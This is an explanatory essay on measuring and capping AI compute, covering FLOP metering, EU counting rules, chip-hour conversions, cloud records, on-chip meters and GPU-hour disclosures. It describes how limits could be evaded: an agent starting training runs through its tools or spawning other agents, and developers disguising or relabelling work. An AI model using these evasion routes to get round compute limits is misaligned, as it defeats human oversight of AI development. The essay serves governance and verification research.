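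The remaining option is to count FLOP, with an operator assigning each token a count based on the parameters it uses and its position in the text. Like gas, the total is the same on any hardware, and it doesn't depend on number format or batch size. Also like gas, it is a poor measure of time and energy, which per token depend heavily on memory traffic and on how many users a chip serves at once.

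### Work done by the agent's tools

A limit on an agent's own tokens or FLOP does not count the computation its tools perform. A command of about 60 tokens can start a training run on 16 H100s. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^12 operations to write that command, while the chips perform about 4 × 10^20 in a day at 30% utilisation, or 50 million times as many. The training run could also continue after the agent had reached its limit and stopped.

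Agents can also start other agents. If each new agent gets its own allowance, as each lemma does in Lean, limiting each agent does not limit the total computation.

Ethereum closes this gap by applying one gas limit to everything a transaction sets off. When a contract calls another, it passes on part of its remaining gas, and whatever the second contract uses counts against the original sender's limit. A contract with a million gas left can pass on at most 984,375. A user can still split a large job into several transactions, but the limit on each block restricts the total. An operator could similarly require an agent to give each agent it starts a share of its own allowance, and set a limit for all agents together.

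This works on Ethereum because every contract runs on the same metered machine, but an agent's tools often run on somebody else's computers. The operator could deduct a fixed number of tokens per call, say 1,000 for a web search, which is reasonable for a tool that always does about the same amount of work. For a tool that runs arbitrary programs, a fixed deduction would repeat the mistake of 2016, when a 20-gas instruction could set off a search of the disk. The operator could instead run such programs in a system like Wasmtime and deduct their fuel from the agent's budget, converting fuel to FLOP at a stated rate. For outside services, the operator would have to rely on the provider's own count or block the agent from using them.

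## Measuring the total: chip-hours, counters and the boundary of a training run

An Ethereum transaction has a clear beginning and end, so every node adds up the same instructions. Training a model has no clear boundary, because developers also run experiments beforehand, generate training text with older models, train other models to score the results, and test versions they never release. Someone has to decide which of this work counts toward the model's total before it can be measured.

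### What belongs to a training run

The European Commission expects developers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities when they decide whether it passes the threshold of 10^25 operations. For less powerful general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters.

The compute a model uses to generate synthetic training data counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10 and discards the rest, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the best 10. If a developer merges the parameters of existing models or starts training from them, the compute that trained those models counts too.

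The Commission lets developers leave out:

- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, if they help only through what people learn from them
- the training of the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an older one's outputs
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
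- synthetic data that anyone can download, because it may be impossible to tell from other public text
- intermediate results that the chips recalculate to save memory

The rules on discarded samples and failed experiments can conflict. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the best. If the other nine are like the 90 discarded samples, they count toward the total, but if they are experiments that taught the staff something, they don't. The exemption covers compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", so the answer seems to depend on who picks the best version. On a literal reading, it wouldn't cover experiments run by an AI agent that applied the lessons itself, so the exemption would shrink as developers handed more of their research to AI.

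In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre sets the boundary by starting from an output and including every computation that could have changed it. These computations form a graph like the one in the red-blue pebble game. For a model's finished parameters, the graph includes the training of the reward model, the training of the parent model, and whatever went into the parent. Some of the text on the web also came from AI models, so the graph needs a cut-off. One workable cut-off is any point where a person has substantially reworked the material.

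The two rules can give very different totals for the same model. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, generates a trillion tokens of practice text. The developer adds the best tenth to the training data of a smaller model, which has 40 billion parameters and also trains on 15 trillion tokens. These amounts and the others in the table are invented.

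| Work | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Commission's rule | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the new model | 3.6 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the practice text, including the discarded 90% | 0.8 | Counts | Counts |
| Training the reward model | 0.2 | Left out | Counts |
| Recalculated intermediate results | 0.4 | Left out | Counts |
| Training the parent model | 36 | Left out | Counts |
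| Failed experiments that only people learned from | 2.0 | Left out | Left out at the human cut-off |
| Tests of the finished model | 0.1 | Left out | Left out |
| **Total** | | **5.3** | **41.9** |

The model is at about half the EU's threshold under the Commission's rule and four times the threshold under the causal graph. This eightfold difference comes almost entirely from the parent model. It is larger than the difference between counting every operation equally and counting a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

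For a cap, the graph is the safer rule because a developer can't lower the total by moving work into an earlier model. But it is harder to apply, because the parent may belong to another company that keeps its total secret. Adding the totals together also counts shared work more than once. If a developer distils ten models from the same parent, the parent's 3.6 × 10^25 operations appear in all ten totals, although the chips performed them once. An inspector would have to remove these duplicates before comparing the declared totals with the work the chips could have done.

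### Fine-tuning and reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, look for a middle course. They would count fine-tuning only if it adds up to more than 15% of the compute that trained the original model. Their reasoning starts from a published scaling law, by which a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. The error of comparable models varies by about 1%, so it has to fall by about 2% before anyone can be 95% sure that the model has improved. The increase in compute that achieves this is

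0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up. The aim is to spare the many people who adapt existing models with little compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

In the invented run, reinforcement learning takes 25% as much compute as pre-training, so all of it would count. If the developer had stopped reinforcement learning at 14%, none of it would count. Under a cap, the exemption would therefore raise the limit by up to 15%.

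Prediction error is also a poor test of what further training adds, since o1 far outscored GPT-4o at about the same pre-training loss. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Their worked example seems to contain a mistake. They write that the rule would bring models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the American threshold of 10^26, but adding 15% gives only about 1.7 × 10^25. A model would have to start at about 8.7 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold that way.

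The European Commission sets a much higher threshold for companies that adapt someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and then they have to document only the modification.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways for regulators to handle distillation. The rules could apply to the new model whenever its parent is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the parent. Regulators could also assume that reusing a model cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and adjust the total to match. That factor is high for distillation. It is based largely on how much smaller the new models were than their parents, but in the data they plot, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. A tenfold saving is better supported for a related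 technique in reinforcement learning, where an agent that learned from trained agents matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.

Developers can also move compute out of training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for about a hundredfold cut in training compute. They therefore want regulators to consider the compute a model uses when it runs, which neither the EU's threshold nor President Biden's order included.

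### Converting chip-hours

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check developers' claims: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what it did, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Audits and software records usually start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran. A large developer has several kinds of chip, so somebody has to convert the hours into a common unit before adding them.

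Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, converts chips of every type into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed for dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

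The rating depends on the choice of 8-bit speed. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit numbers, so the 4-bit column below compares the other chips with its 8-bit speed:

| Chip | Rating by 8-bit speed | Rating by 4-bit speed | Rating by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

An H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100 by arithmetic speed but slightly more than a whole one by memory bandwidth. Most chips would get the same rating by 16-bit speed as by 8-bit speed, except those without 8-bit circuits. If such a chip matches the H100 at 16 bits, it presumably counts as a full H100-equivalent, but it would do only half as much work as an H100 on a job in 8-bit numbers.

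The choice of conversion also affects how much of a company's compute counts as research. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 GB300s for research and 300,000 H100s to serve customers. Research uses 25% of the chips, 46% of the H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, and 72% by 4-bit speed. A rule that limited research to half of a company's compute would allow this under the 8-bit conversion and forbid it under the 4-bit one.

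Epoch AI's figures are for tracking the industry and wouldn't be accurate enough to enforce a limit. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers their capacity from evidence such as electricity supply and spending, and reports a range of plausible values.

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers already keep exact records of chip-hours for billing. Most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2026 came from such providers, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A provider can therefore supply two terms of the Commission's hardware formula, the number of chips and their running time, without asking the developer.

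Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers also keep these records for regulators, as banks do for anti-money-laundering authorities. Providers have billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which Heim and colleagues think are probably enough to tell large-scale training from running a finished model and to estimate how much compute a job used. Providers can't learn what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation, without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing services may one day let customers prove such things without revealing anything else, but they need more research.

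A provider could therefore measure a job but couldn't apply most of the boundary rules to it. A failed experiment and a pre-training run of the same size look much alike from outside, yet the Commission counts only the pre-training run. If a developer rents from several providers, none of them sees the total, so a regulator would have to collect their records and add them up.

Google and Meta own data centres, so the compute provider and the developer are parts of the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company supplies to itself, but the records would then come from the company under inspection and provide much less independent evidence. They also concede that methods of classifying jobs aren't yet robust against customers who disguise their jobs, and that developers could move to countries with looser rules.

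A US rule of 16 November 2026 gives providers abroad a reason to find out who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that exporters need a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The government treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. The rule limits the size of a cluster but not the total work it does. At 30% utilisation in a 16-bit format, 760 H100s would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations in 51 days.

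### Counting on the chip

The meter can instead be built into the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes two additions to each chip. A "Guarantee Processor" would monitor the chip's work and check it against agreed rules, and a "Secure Enclosure" would protect the equipment from tampering. If the purpose is only to measure, it is enough that inspectors can tell afterwards whether somebody has opened the enclosure. To enforce a cap, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before anyone gets through, because an operator could otherwise break the meter and carry on past the limit.

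Their detailed example is a training run spread over many chips. Each chip counts its operations and sends a signed log along with the data it passes to other chips. The signature is a number calculated from the log with a secret key inside the equipment. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed the log. The finished parameters would come with a record of the computation that produced them.

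Adding up the logs can count the same work more than once. Suppose chip A does 5 units of work and sends the results to chips B and C. Each of them does 3 units and sends its results to chip D, which does 4. The total is 15. If each chip added the totals it received to its own, D would receive 8 from B and 8 from C and report 20, counting A's work twice. Chips exchange results throughout a training run, so the error would soon become enormous. Each log has to identify the individual pieces of work so that the next chip can remove the duplicates. The result would be Aguirre's graph, recorded as the computation happens. It could include the parent model too, if the parent also ran on chips with meters. The counter would still need rules for packed numbers and skipped zeros.

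Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put such equipment:

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
| Add it to existing chips | Works with chips already in use | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Change the chip's firmware, its low-level built-in code | No new hardware | Needs the manufacturer's help, and auditors may find it hard to check |
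| Run software on the processors that manage the chips | Quickest for outsiders to develop | Depends on the limited security of existing hardware |

One proposal for getting the strongest guarantees is to place the meter on the path that data takes in and out of the chip, perhaps by redesigning the part that connects the chip to the network. Auditors then wouldn't have to trust the chip's own records.

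When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, the Guarantee Processor, the Secure Enclosure and the system for counting operations across chips were only designs. They mention a working prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing software to keep a credible record of how a developer trained a model. That software relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can produce evidence of which program is running.

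Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. They roughly estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the equipment into all leading chips, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the change would be complete between about mid-2030 and late 2034. That month, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who describes himself as a non-expert, reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and concluded that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The Institute for Progress also treats verification as something still to be built. Its recommendations include constructing a fully verifiable data centre and starting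 federal research programmes on verification.

### Accounting for every GPU-hour

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose a scheme that companies could start without new hardware. A company would keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (chip-hours). It would classify the work, publish each category's share of the total, and have an outside auditor check the shares.

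Each entry would give the number of hours, the type of chip, when it was used, and the person or account responsible. Research entries would also link to the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started. Nobody could then hide a training run behind an agent's tools, at least on the company's own machines. Entries for customer use would give the model and the number of tokens, and record whether the text was later used for training. They would include transcripts unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep any.

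The company would then convert the hours of different chips into one unit and divide the work into capabilities research and everything else, with AI doing part of the sorting. Capabilities work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many borderline cases. Idle chips get a category of their own. They give two examples of what a company might publish, one for a company working as it likes and the other for one that has moved compute away from capabilities research:

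| Use of compute | Unrestricted | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later goes into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the company's capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

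This scheme avoids the boundary problem because nobody has to decide which model an experiment belongs to. It also accounts for idle chips, which anyone searching for hidden training would otherwise have to explain. But it limits only the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, so a company that doubled its fleet could do twice as much under the same 15% cap. The results would also depend on the chip conversion ratios, which is why Dean and Larsen want companies to publish them.

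A company might publish the disclosure every two weeks, with an estimate of the likely error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it classes as outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to their compute. This makes it hard to hide one big project. If 10% of the compute in those projects really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%. The reader or auditor would still have to recognise the work from its description.

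Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues with medium confidence that nearly every limit on AI research inputs needs records like these, because a company could get around any such limit by using unmonitored compute. The draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* supports keeping detailed records as well as totals. It predicts that checking only aggregates, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and use, won't be enough.

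Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Two of their main concerns are work on outside computers missing from the log and capabilities research labeled as something else. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6%, even under that pressure. This figure is their judgement of a proposed system, not the result of a trial.

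If it means 6% of a company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. That gap may be tolerable in a scheme meant to slow research by reducing its share from 66%, but it would be far too large under a cap on individual training runs. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in about 16 hours at 30% utilisation in a 16-bit format.
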